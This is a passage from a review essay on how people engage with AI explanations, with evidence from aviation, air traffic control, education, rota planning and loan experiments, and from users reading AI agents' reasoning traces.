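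That interpretation goes a little beyond the evidence. The statistical test of trust compared all three displays together, so the overall difference could come mainly from the probability. The questionnaire also measured trust in the planner, such as whether pilots would feel comfortable relying on it in future, rather than how much they valued the written reasons. The computer logged clicks but not gaze, and the reasons appeared in the same window as the recommendation, so a pilot could read them in full without leaving a trace in the log. Some may have read them, found nothing surprising and done what they were already inclined to do after seeing the probability.

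One pilot seems not to have understood how the planner worked. In an interview after the simulation, he suggested a decision-making method that was effectively the one the planner already used. Sadler and colleagues take this as a sign that the display should explain the planner's logic better. It could equally mean that he had little reason to study the logic while six aircraft were waiting to land.

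In Sadler and colleagues' study, pilots accepted 79% to 95% of the planner's runway recommendations for low-risk aircraft and 73% to 86% for high-risk aircraft, depending on the display. The difference by risk was statistically significant, but the differences between displays were not. The results therefore don't support the statement in the paper's abstract and conclusion that more explanation led pilots to agree with the planner more.

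Agreement was also already high, so no display could have raised it much. Five of the 12 pilots accepted every low-risk recommendation even with the basic display. For the high-risk aircraft, six pilots accepted every recommendation when they saw the probability alone, but only two did so when they also saw the written reasons. Perhaps the reasons led some pilots to look for a better option. With so few pilots, the difference could easily be due to chance, but it is a reason not to rule out that the text affected some pilots' choices.

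This experiment can't show that less checking did any harm, although the false fire warnings make it sound dangerous. The recommended runway was always the best that the planner could find, and the researchers did not include deliberately bad recommendations. A pilot who accepted a 95% option without opening the weather broadcast lost nothing and gained time for the next aircraft. NASA built the planner partly to save operators the work of gathering this information, so it intended some reduction in checking. Results from Skitka's students suggest that many people would go along with a wrong probability if the planner gave it without any sign of doubt.

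A pilot could accept all of the planner's risk estimates and still have a good reason to reject its choice of airport. The pilots said that in a real emergency they would care about the distance to the airport and whether their airline had services and facilities there. The planner's main factors did not include the airline's services and facilities.

Pilots seemed to believe the planner's estimates more readily than its claim to have found the best option. For high-risk aircraft, they checked the recommended airport less often when they could see the probability, but still looked at alternatives about three-quarters of the time. Sadler and colleagues tentatively suggest that a pilot who believes a high estimate can accept it and move on, while one who believes a low estimate feels compelled to look for something better. If so, a single trust score cannot capture how pilots respond, because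 the same trust in the number would lead to less searching when the estimate is high and plenty when it is low.

In a US Army study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 military aviators worked on four simulated flying tasks at once, with automation available for each. Neither their general tendency to trust technology nor their trust in this automation predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to hand over tasks that kept changing, such as tracking a target, and more likely to follow prompts to switch the automation on when their mental workload was high. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link between trust and use, and the study did not involve explanations. But it suggests that an explanation could raise trust ratings without making people rely on a system more.

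### Support before the emergency

When asked about improvements, pilots in the diversion experiment most often requested fewer menus. To check a recommendation, they had to open one menu for the weather and another for the charts, then repeat this for each alternative. Many wanted the local weather always displayed and the right charts to appear automatically with the recommendation. These changes would make recommendations quicker to verify, whereas the written reasons had given pilots more to read about the planner's own assessment.

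Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested a design closer to what those pilots wanted. They observe that a diversion comes at the end of a long process. Even on an uneventful flight, pilots monitor the conditions around them and prepare a plan B. Many airlines also teach a fixed sequence for decisions, in which pilots establish the facts, list the options, weigh risks and benefits, and pause before deciding. A system that first appears in an emergency and names an airport skips to the end of this sequence, so the pilot has to reason backwards from the recommendation to the facts that might justify it.

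Thirty-two professional pilots made a series of diversion decisions with one of four kinds of support. All four kinds included a map and a table of nearby airports with details such as weather, runways and fuel remaining on arrival.

- In the recommendation version, the pilot selected the type of emergency, and the system then ranked the airports and marked up to three as recommended. Yellow and red highlights showed where an airport barely met or failed to meet one of its criteria.
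- In the continuous version, the system never recommended an airport. Throughout normal flight, it highlighted possible problems at the airports nearby, such as a wet runway, and it adjusted the highlights when an emergency occurred.
- The combined version gave continuous support during normal flight and added recommendations in an emergency.
- The baseline version had the map and table without any AI.

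In the first version, the yellow cell was a reason for a ranking. Pilots could use it to judge the system's advice, but they saw it only after an emergency had begun and a ranking was already in front of them. In the second version, pilots had continuous support and saw the same cell as a fact about an airport, which they could use to form their own view while they still had time.

Zhang and colleagues found that continuous support helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, and that pilots accepted it better. When the system added recommendations in an emergency, pilots also decided faster. The researchers had expected this combination to work because pilots would already be engaged with the information when a recommendation appeared. They caution that the benefit is fragile, since pilots' own reasoning can still be disrupted. Based on the pilots' comments, they conclude that designers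 should focus less on recommendations and more on helping pilots gather information quickly.

Like the simulated ward, the experiment supports letting people form a view before they see a recommendation. It also suggests that people who ask for more information about a recommendation do not necessarily want to know how the AI works. A pilot who asks why the system recommends one airport may mainly want to know about the runway and the weather there.

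### Controllers watching an agent

Air traffic controllers face a similar choice about how to use AI advice, but must consider many aircraft at once. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports early findings from a British project to develop AI agents that could suggest instructions for aircraft, such as a change of height or direction. Controllers commented aloud as they watched two agents, Hawk and Falcon, manage simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules and selects one instruction at a time, while Falcon plans for all the aircraft together.

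For both agents, the display marked the "relevant aircraft", the other traffic that limited what the agent could safely do with the aircraft in question. Falcon's display also drew its planned routes. The researchers chose these explanations after discussions with controllers, to match how controllers already think about traffic.

The controllers used the markings to find faults. Hawk had marked one aircraft as relevant because another was catching up with it, but the controllers pointed out that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". The marking let them see that the agent was being overcautious and why, which is what supporters of explanations hope for. The controllers knew enough to recognise the mistake, and they could compare the agent's judgement with the traffic on the same screen.

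In another case, the controllers couldn't understand why Hawk was still steering an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation. Falcon's fuller plans had advantages, but one comment was "it is a lot to interpret". Showing more of an agent's reasoning gave controllers more to judge it by, but also more work. Procter and colleagues think that more complex agents will need better displays.

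The controllers found the explanations helpful to some extent, but they did not trust an agent just because they could see what it was doing. They wanted it to control traffic as a competent colleague would, and they often thought it fell short. One described growing increasingly negative as an agent repeated the same failure. Even a safe, easy-to-follow agent could lose their trust by handling aircraft in a way they considered poor practice. In the diversion experiment, by contrast, average trust was highest with the fullest explanation, but the planner there had always recommended its best available option. The controllers saw explanations of decisions they could tell were clumsy.

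The researchers had asked these controllers to watch the agents and comment on the displays, so their attention to both is unsurprising. The sessions did not measure whether explanations changed the instructions controllers gave. Controllers responsible for the traffic themselves would have less time to work out why an agent had marked an aircraft, and might do so only when its suggestion already looked wrong.

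## Study participants who missed an instruction hidden in the explanation

An online study of student drop-out suggests that people without professional training also read explanations more carefully when the AI's suggestion looks wrong to them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues at the University of Bremen set out to compare ways of presenting explanations, assuming that participants would read them. When the data suggested otherwise, they examined how long people spent on the explanations and what changed their minds. They chose these questions after seeing the data, so the findings need confirmation from studies designed to test them.

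Each participant predicted whether 15 students at Portuguese universities would graduate or drop out, supposedly so that those at risk could get extra help. A table showed each student's grades, credits, family background, tuition payments and debts. The participant made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice, without learning which answers were right. The researchers deliberately limited the AI to 11 correct suggestions out of 15, or 73%.

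One group saw the suggestions without explanations. The other three groups saw feature importance, shown as red and green highlighting in the table, as a bar chart or as written text. The analysis covers 283 people, with 63 to 74 in each group.

### An instruction that 87% did not follow

In the second round of the study, which introduced the bar charts and texts, the researchers added two attention checks. One was an ordinary survey question that specified which answer to pick, and the researchers excluded the 8.7% of participants who failed it. The other was an instruction, hidden in one explanation, to choose the wrong option, which went against both the student's data and the AI's suggestion. Of those who passed the ordinary check, 87% did not follow the hidden instruction.

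The timings also suggest that people read little. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. One written explanation reproduced in the paper is about 270 words long, which would take most people about a minute to read. Near the end, it mentions that being male slightly lowered the student's predicted chance of graduating. Supporters of explanations hope that people will catch this sort of possible discrimination, but someone who stopped after the first paragraph would not have seen it.

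The 87% figure probably overstates how little people read explanations in general. Spillner and colleagues concede that the instruction was "too well hidden". Some participants may also have read it and refused to give an answer they believed was wrong. Most importantly, the instruction appeared in the easiest of the 15 cases. Every participant's first choice was correct, and the AI agreed with all of them, so they had little reason to study its explanation. The test shows that few people read every word of an explanation for an answer they already accept, but not how many would have missed the instruction if the AI had disagreed with them.

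The fastest participants did not make more mistakes than the others. The researchers had expected them to, because they first suspected that the people who missed the instruction had not taken the task seriously. Participants were right in 65.5% of their first choices and 72.3% of their final ones. Final choices made in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took more than 20 seconds. The quick deciders were clearly not clicking at random, though this doesn't mean that deciding quickly helped, since people probably took longer over harder cases.

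The improvement from 65.5% to 72.3% is not evidence that the explanations helped, because it includes people who saw no explanation, and anyone who accepted every suggestion would have scored about 73%. The paper also doesn't compare whether people read the explanations with how highly they rated them. It shows that people can be given an explanation without reading it, but provides little evidence about whether they valued it.

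### When the AI disagreed

Participants took 54% as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with their first one as when it disagreed. After agreement, they changed their answer in 0.68% of cases. This time difference appeared in every group, including the one without explanations, so participants must have spent some of the extra time after a disagreement reconsidering the student rather than reading.

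When the AI disagreed, participants switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. The odds of switching were about five times as high with a bar chart as with no explanation, and more than six times as high with a text explanation, although both estimates are very imprecise. Participants with either explanation also spent three to four times as long on their final choice. These explanations seem to have influenced decisions, even if few people read them in full. However, the bar-chart and text groups took part in the second round, when a different model produced the suggestions, and this could account for part of the difference.

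Explanations improve decisions only if people switch to the AI's answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong. The table shows how often participants switched after disagreeing with the AI.

| Participants | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48% | 34% |
| Text, with experience of AI | 51% | 37% |
| Text, no experience of AI | 77% | 73% |
| Bar chart, with experience of AI | 53% | 59% |

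Among people new to AI, the texts were almost as persuasive when the suggestion was wrong as when it was right. The researchers compared these subgroups without a statistical test, so small differences between them mean little. But *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports something similar from a later experiment, in which explanations written by a language model made people rely more on AI predictions without making their decisions more accurate. Participants who saw only the prediction followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones. Explanations increased reliance on incorrect predictions at least as much as on correct ones.

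### Shift planners who welcomed the explanations

In Rollwagen and colleagues' eye-tracking study, 16 participants reviewed AI suggestions for changing a rota. Twelve were ward managers or assistant managers who regularly planned shifts at a German hospital, so the task was familiar to them, and the other four were nurses. The researchers balanced the order in which participants saw the versions with and without explanations, and asked them to think aloud. Each explanation was a few words of grey text under the suggestion.

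Eleven participants described the explanations as meaningful and useful, and several said the explanations would make them more willing to act on the advice. Participants looked at the explanations but accepted about as many suggestions with them as without. Their confidence in their decisions also barely changed, averaging 5.75 out of 7 with explanations and 5.69 without.

Rollwagen and colleagues think the explanations mainly reassured the planners, who then spent less of their time checking the rota. That is plausible, but eye-tracking glasses can't record why someone looks away. The analysis also counted how many suggestions people accepted, not which ones, so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

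The planners' opinions were also less clear-cut than their comments suggest. Their questionnaire scores for trust, user experience and explainability did not differ significantly between the two versions. The study therefore found a gap between the planners' favourable comments and their unchanged decisions, but not between their ratings and their decisions.

Three participants never noticed the explanations. Another saw them but complained of "far too much text", even though each explanation was only a few words long. The three who missed the explanations did not deliberately ignore them, and larger or better-placed text alone might have changed what they did.

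The effect on confidence was much clearer in another part of the experiment, where participants looked at forecasts of staffing needs with or without a shaded band showing the AI's uncertainty. Average confidence was 5.00 out of 7 without the band and 3.94 with it. Many people noticed the band but misread it, judging uncertainty by how high it rose on the chart instead of how wide it was.

### Students who never asked why

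An explanation that people have to open is easier to study, because the computer can record whether they open it. In *Toward Personalized XAI* (2021), Conati, Barral and colleagues added a button labelled "Why am I delivered this hint?" to a tutoring program. The program taught students an algorithm for solving puzzles with constraints, and gave hints when it predicted that a student was not learning well. The button led to up to six pages on how the program had assessed the student and chosen the hint.

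Of the 30 students who received hints and had the button, six never pressed it. Three said the hints were already clear enough. The other three had not wanted the hints, and one of them wrote, "I prefer to just skip and continue my job." All six had received one to three hints, so they had few chances to become curious.

The other 24 students opened explanations for about three-quarters of their hints. They looked at the explanations for an average of 38.5 seconds per hint, but individual averages ranged from less than a second to more than two minutes. They trusted the hints more and found them more helpful than 17 students whose program had no explanations, but they did not learn significantly more. Between tests taken before and after using the program, they achieved 49% of their possible improvement, compared with 45% for students without explanations.

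Conati and colleagues excluded the six students who had shown no interest, which may partly explain the higher ratings. The explanations were also about the program's reasoning rather than the algorithm the students had to learn, so a student could find them interesting, trust the hints more as a result, and still have no particular reason to do better on the test.

Three years later, the same research group tried to get more students to open the explanations. Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, recruited only students who scored low on conscientiousness and on enjoyment of demanding thought. The earlier results suggested that such students might benefit from explanations but give them little attention. Nine of the sixteen students who used the original program never opened an explanation. Of those nine, four saw no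 need for one, three had not noticed the button and two did not want to be distracted from the puzzle.

For another 20 students, the first page of the explanation appeared automatically with each hint. This group looked at explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds in the original group, and made 70% of the possible improvement on the test, compared with 20%. The difference is large, but the study was small and needs repeating. More reading did not always go with more learning, since the two students in the original group who spent by far the longest on the later explanation pages learned very little.

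Students who saw explanations automatically used them more but tended to rate them as more distracting and confusing, although the difference in ratings was not statistically significant. The comparison was also uneven, because the only students in the original group who rated the explanations were those who had chosen to open them. The effect of showing the page automatically faded, with students typically looking at it for 5 to 40 seconds the first few times and for 5 seconds or less after that.

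Having to click also seems to discourage people from checking an AI system's sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 189 of 308 participants never clicked on any of the sources given with a language model's answers. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the documents opened on the same page, and most people read them. Many participants in the 2025 study read the explanations, which were already on their screens. They often noticed when an explanation was inconsistent, and they agreed less often with answers that had inconsistent explanations.

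### Ratings and substitute tasks

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people's opinions of an explanation predict how well they decide with it. If they did, researchers could rely on questionnaires. The study also tested a common proxy task, a simpler substitute for the real decision, in which people use an explanation to predict what the AI will decide.

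Both of their online experiments used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether a meal's fat content was above a certain percentage and was correct 75% of the time. One type of explanation showed four photographs of meals the AI considered similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and then predicted the AI's answer. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's advice and both types of explanation.

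People predicting the AI's answers preferred the photographs by 62% to 38%, while those making the real decision preferred the ingredient lists by 63% to 37% and also trusted them more. But when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with photographs and only 48% with ingredients. The proxy task of predicting the AI's answers did not reveal this difference, because people did it equally well with both types of explanation.

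Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but can skip it when judging a meal. They saw a possible sign of this when 11 other people made the real decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the photographs, as most people had in the proxy task. Talking through each decision may have made them pay more attention to the explanations. The same could be true of Rollwagen and colleagues' shift planners, who also thought aloud.

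In the 2020 experiment, people were right 74% of the time when the AI explained its advice, 68% with advice alone and 46% without the AI. They also rated the AI as more helpful when it gave explanations. Their ratings therefore reflected the benefit of having an explanation fairly well, but poorly predicted which type would help them catch the AI's mistakes.

Researchers still use the prediction task, but they are more cautious about what it can show. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats it as a minimum requirement, on the grounds that an explanation is unlikely to improve decisions if people can't even use it to predict the AI's answers in a controlled setting. Passing that test doesn't mean that a person and an AI will work well together.

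Later experiments have also found that opinions and performance can diverge. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions alone, then with the AI's answer, and finally with its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, when they saw the explanation, although their confidence increased over the three stages. Warren and colleagues' participants rated written explanations as more helpful than a restatement of the AI's verdict, but the explanations did not change how much they relied on the verdicts.

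In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) included some explanations designed to be useless. Their 189 participants practised choosing the best age to claim US Social Security, the state pension. After each attempt, one group received useful explanations, another received text with no new information, and a third received no explanation. Everyone then took a test without help. The group given useful explanations made smaller errors than the group given useless ones, so they must have read and understood at least some of the text. But the two groups rated their explanations equally satisfying.

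## Loan decisions in which people could decline the explanation

An explanation can contain something a person would rather not know, such as evidence that a profitable recommendation is discriminatory. The students who never pressed the "Why" button faced little risk of this. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), by an economist at Harvard Business School, describes an experiment in which people acting as loan officers chose whether to see an AI system's prediction and whether to see the reasons for it. A second experiment measured how much people would pay for an explanation.

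The experiments mainly measured people's choices and how much money they bid, not how they rated explanations. They therefore show people avoiding and undervaluing explanations, rather than praising them and then leaving them unread. *Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of the research, contrasts the results with a finding that 85% of businesses think transparency is critical to winning consumers' trust, though that finding comes from a separate group of people who were asked something else.

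### Two loans and two ways of paying people

Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, reports that Chan recruited 2,512 people online to review pairs of requests for $10,000 loans from unemployed people who needed money for living expenses. Participants saw details about each borrower, such as income, family size, race and gender. In each pair, the AI labelled one borrower low risk, with an estimated chance of default below 10%, and the other high risk, with an estimated chance above 90%.

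Participants could follow the AI and fund only the low-risk borrower, or override it and fund both. (The Harvard summary instead describes a single loan that participants divided between the two.) The borrowers and the money were real. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* was Chan's (2025) registered plan, under which a participant's response, if randomly selected, would alone determine what the lender did. Most people's choices probably affected nobody, but participants couldn't know in advance whether theirs would count.

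Half of the participants were due a fixed bonus. For the other half, the bonus depended on loan repayment, which gave them the same financial interest as the lender. According to *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper by the research library Altiorem, the fixed bonus was $0.50 and the repayment bonus was $1.00.

Chan expected the repayment bonus to increase demand for the AI's prediction and reduce demand for the explanation. A prediction helps someone who earns more when borrowers repay, while the reasons behind it might make the profitable choice harder to defend. When given the choice, about 80% of participants asked to see the prediction, but only about 45% asked to see the explanation. As Chan expected, people on the repayment bonus were more likely than the others to ask for the prediction, and 8.8 percentage points more likely to decline the explanation.

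Altiorem also gives that last difference as a 19.5% increase, which implies that about 45% of people on the fixed bonus declined the explanation too. The repayment bonus can therefore account for only a modest part of the avoidance.

### What people were avoiding

Willful ignorance means deliberately avoiding morally relevant information. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviews research that studies it with a simple game. One person chooses between option A, which pays them $6, and option B, which pays them $5. Their choice also determines whether a second person gets $1 or $5, but the chooser doesn't know which option is better for that person. They can find out for free by clicking a button. Someone who doesn't click can take the $6 and truthfully say they didn't know it would hurt anyone.

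In the original version of this experiment, 44% of participants did not click. Grossman and Hua combined 14 studies and found that 45% of people (1,492 of 3,332) did not click, with rates ranging from 16% to 73% across studies. They caution that inattention or short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizable portion of these choices.

People may also skip a loan explanation for an innocent reason. If they already have the AI's risk figure and want the bonus, they may see no use for an explanation. Chan tested this by varying what the explanation might reveal. Some participants received a hint that the AI might use financial factors, some that it might use demographic factors, and some received no hint. In another version, Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail, whether their phone number was odd or even.

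In a version that drew attention to checking for fairness, people on the repayment bonus declined the explanation more often than people on the fixed bonus, by about 10 percentage points. That gap almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the demographic ones, and it faded when Chan framed the explanation as purely financial. If people on the repayment bonus simply had less use for reasons, the gap should have appeared in every version. A general dislike of extra reading would not produce this pattern either. Willful ignorance explains it better, at least for the extra avoidance that came with the repayment bonus. It is less clear why so many people on the fixed bonus also declined.

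How a screen presents the choice can also matter a great deal. In one experiment that Grossman and Hua describe, the share of people who stayed ignorant fell sharply when they had to actively choose whether to see the information, and fell further when the information appeared by default. Other research they review found more willful ignorance under time pressure. A lender that displays explanations automatically might see much less avoidance than one that puts them behind a button, although its staff might still not read them.

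### What people did once they knew

Chan's plan also included participants who would always see the explanation and others who never would. These groups matter because people who choose to look may already care more about fairness, so the effect of the information can't be measured from their decisions alone. Some explanations attributed the high-risk rating to the borrower's finances alone, and others to race and gender as well. The explanations used SHAP, the same method as the charts that heart specialists welcomed in interviews.

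When the explanation revealed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override it and fund both borrowers. Altiorem gives the increase as 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, which implies a rise from about 18% to about 26%. On those figures, roughly three-quarters of people still accepted the AI's recommendation even though they knew it was based partly on race and gender.

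Those who overrode the AI do not seem to have thought it was inaccurate. The results stayed the same when Chan controlled for participants' estimates of its future performance, which they had a financial incentive to get right. They apparently objected to how the AI reached its prediction, even if they thought the prediction might be correct. So the explanation changed some decisions, unlike the feature lists in the intensive-care experiments, which had no visible effect on decisions. People who declined the explanation were avoiding information that could have affected their decisions.

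Chan also examined how other people judge this kind of ignorance. Participants could pay one cent for each dollar they took from another participant's bonus, up to $10. They considered someone who had known that the AI used race, someone who had not known, and someone who had chosen not to find out. According to Altiorem, people on the repayment bonus who accepted biased recommendations lost an average of 13.3% of their earnings. Penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender mattered.

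Declining the explanation therefore did little to protect people from others' disapproval, though it may have made them more comfortable with their decision. Because punishing someone cost almost nothing, the penalties may exaggerate how strongly people felt. Grossman and Hua cite an experiment in which ignorance did protect people from blame, so the result may depend on the setting.

### Bidding for an explanation

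In the first experiment, people could have a selfish reason to avoid an explanation. The second removed the conflict between fairness and money, and tested whether people could recognise when an explanation would help them. Chan (2025), in *Value of AI Explanations*, set out a plan for 1,000 participants, who would go through these steps:

1. The participant sees a past loan applicant whom the AI has labelled as having a high risk of default, and has to predict whether that person repaid.
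2. The participant bids for a one-line explanation that names the main feature behind the label.
3. The participant receives a free private note, which says that the applicant spent a two-year gap in employment on an accredited training programme.
4. The participant bids for an explanation again.

The AI was trained on records in which an employment gap usually meant that someone had lost a job. It had no information about the training programme, so participants could use the note to detect a possible mistake.

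Chan used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method to measure willingness to pay, the most that someone would pay for the explanation. The participant states a maximum price, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the stated maximum is at least as high as the drawn price, the participant buys the explanation at the drawn price. Otherwise, they keep their money and don't see the explanation. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) uses the method to measure demand for an AI tool, and its participants pay from a fixed sum that the researchers give everyone.

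This method rewards honest bids because the bid determines whether people buy, but not what they pay. Suppose an explanation is worth 20 cents to someone. If they bid 30 cents and the price is 25, they pay more than it is worth to them. If they bid 10 cents and the price is 15, they miss the chance to buy it for less than it is worth to them.

A bid is stronger evidence of demand than a rating, since people can give a high rating for free. But some people will pay just to satisfy their curiosity. Chan therefore planned to show some participants any explanation they bought only after their prediction was final, when it could no longer help them. Their bids could measure how much people would pay out of curiosity alone.

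Even an honest bid shows only what someone believes the explanation is worth. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) discusses a related limit for products in general. If learning about a product takes too much money or effort, people's bids may not reveal what they would pay if they were well informed.

### An explanation that is useful only with a second fact

An invented example shows why the private note should have raised the bids. Suppose a correct prediction earns $1, and the AI's high-risk label is equally likely to be due to the employment gap or to heavy debts. Without the note, the chance of default is 80% whichever feature produced the label. A participant should predict default either way, so the explanation has no value beyond satisfying curiosity.

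Now the participant reads the note. If the gap produced the label, the AI has mistaken a training course for a lost job, and the chance of default is only, say, 20%. If debts produced the label, it is still 80%. A participant who doesn't know which feature was responsible has to average the two:

½ × 20% + ½ × 80% = 50%

Without the explanation, any prediction is then no better than a coin toss. With it, the participant can predict repayment if the explanation names the gap and default if it names the debts, and either prediction will be right 80% of the time.

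| Chance of a correct prediction | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Without the private note | 80% | 80% |
| With the private note | 50% | 80% |

The explanation is therefore worth up to 30 cents to someone who has the note and nothing to someone without it. The fall from 80% to 50% shows that the participant had been too confident about this applicant, not that the note is harmful.

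After Chan's participants received the note, their willingness to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%, when it should have risen. Perhaps they felt that they now knew enough, but learning that the gap was harmless didn't tell them whether the AI had counted it against the applicant. Other participants received a short guide to the two possible cases, in which the explanation names either the gap or something else, and their willingness to pay rose by 23.7%.

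Everyone bid first without the note and then with it, so fading interest could have lowered the second bid. Fading interest can't explain the whole result, because people with the guide bid in the same order and their bids went up. But the guide may have suggested to some of them that Chan expected a higher bid.

Niederle and Vespa (2023), in *Cognitive Limitations*, call this type of mistake a failure of contingent thinking. People make the right choice when someone points out the possibilities that matter, but don't work through those possibilities on their own. In one of their examples, a jar holds seven red balls and three blue ones, and a committee of three votes on the colour of a ball drawn at random. The committee is made up of the participant and two computers, one that always votes red and one that always votes for the true colour. The participant wins a prize if the majority is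 right.

Blue is the best vote because a participant's vote matters only when the computers disagree, and they disagree only when the ball is blue. Most people vote red because red is more likely. About 15% voted blue, but 54% did when the instructions stressed that their vote would count only if the computers disagreed. To value an explanation correctly, people must similarly imagine the explanations they might get and what they would do after each one. Even with those instructions, 46% voted wrongly, which suggests that guidance won't help everyone.

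Guo and colleagues calculate this kind of value without asking people to judge it, by estimating how much an explanation could add to what people already achieve without it. They applied their method to data from two earlier studies. When people had to detect deception, the explanations could add substantial value, and they did improve people's decisions. When people had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, nearly all the explanations could add almost no value, and Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted that the explanations would fail. Designers could use such a calculation to decide which explanations to show, instead of relying on people to request the useful ones.

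### Loan officers with legal duties

Chan's participants were working online for a bonus of a dollar or less. A professional loan officer has a job to lose, an employer who may review decisions, and a legal duty not to discriminate. These pressures could make officers more likely to read explanations, or more likely to avoid them if a record of opening one could later be evidence that the officer knew about the discrimination.

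The AI in the experiment also openly used race and gender. A US lender with such a model would risk breaking the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, whether or not its loan officers read the explanations. In practice, officers would more often see an ambiguous factor, such as an employment gap, which is more common among women. That would be easier to overlook or justify than an explicit penalty for being female.

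In an April 2026 rule, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" for this kind of indirect discrimination from its regulations under the Act (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The rule's effective date is July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. If legal risk now depends more on intent, lenders may have less reason to look for unequal effects and more reason to worry that an explanation would show what they knew. Chan's experiments did not test this possibility.

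An employer's instructions may affect how well loan officers decide. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports on a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, in which officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to question AI recommendations. This result is about questioning the advice in general, which officers can do without opening the explanation.

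Loan officers may also have more private knowledge to combine with an explanation than Chan's participants did. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, analysed loans from a financial technology company that lends to small businesses. Officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when decisions drew on more soft information, knowledge that is hard to reduce to standard data, such as an impression of the owner's character. Much like a participant with the private note, an officer who knows something the AI doesn't can benefit from finding out which features drove its prediction. Experience might teach officers to recognise this benefit, but they may have to wait months or years to learn whether a borrower repays.

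## People reviewing the reasoning and actions of AI agents

People who work with AI agents may get thousands of words of explanation, compared with one line in Chan's bidding experiment. An agent uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as searching websites, editing files or running commands on a computer. Its user can often read about its reasoning and actions, and may also have to decide many times in one session whether to let it go ahead.

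### What the reviewer sees

Suppose a parent asks an agent whether annual passes to an aquarium would cost the family less than daily tickets. The parent may see several things on the screen:

- a plan to approve before the agent starts, such as finding both prices and comparing them
- a chain of thought, in which the model works out what it needs to know, or a summary of one
- an action trace, which lists the pages the agent opened and why, often with screenshots
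- a prompt that asks permission for a single action, such as running a command or making a payment

An agent's chain of thought and action trace are explanations, but a prompt to approve a command is a request for permission. It shows what the agent is about to do, and the user can approve it without learning why. A plan is also mainly a request, although its steps can show how the agent has understood the task. Someone who approves a dangerous command has failed to scrutinise an action, but this doesn't show whether they would have read the agent's reasons.

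In many products, users can't read the full chain of thought. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) compared what seven AI providers displayed in March 2026. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed a summary of the model's reasoning, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the reasoning itself. Someone who reads a summary sees the provider's shortened version of a text that may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

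### How well people follow a chain of thought

Raw reasoning is hard to read, and people say so when researchers ask them. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, recruited 100 people online and gave each of them five questions with a model's answers and reasoning. There were four types of reasoning, with 25 people rating each:

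- the raw reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a model that writes a long chain of thought
- a summary of that reasoning
- an explanation that another model wrote from it
- a trace that a program had assembled from the relevant facts

The raw reasoning scored about 3.4 out of 5 on questions such as whether people could follow each step, while the other types scored between 4.2 and 4.9. Participants also found the raw reasoning much more demanding and frustrating. Yet when the researchers trained four smaller models on the same kinds of text, the raw reasoning worked best for three of them.

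People who gave raw reasoning these ratings and then skipped it would be consistent. But the experiment collected only ratings and did not test whether anyone could find a mistake.

*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people understood R1's reasoning. Its 18 participants each studied the reasoning on three problems, one as plain text and two in interactive displays that divided it into labelled phases with summaries. With the displays, participants tended to describe the model's strategy more completely and found the work easier. They were not significantly faster or better at judging whether the model's answer was right, but 17 of the 18 had already judged correctly with plain text. The problems were easy, such as finding how many hair clips a girl sold in two months if she sold 48 in the first and half as many in the second.

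One participant said they can miss useful points in the plain text "because I just give up on reading it". Another compared the plain text to a book without chapters. The displays also showed how repetitive the reasoning was. In one trace, 88% of the steps checked or refined work the model had already done. One participant noticed that the model had solved all three problems by the end of the second of its four phases, so a reader who stopped there might not have missed much.

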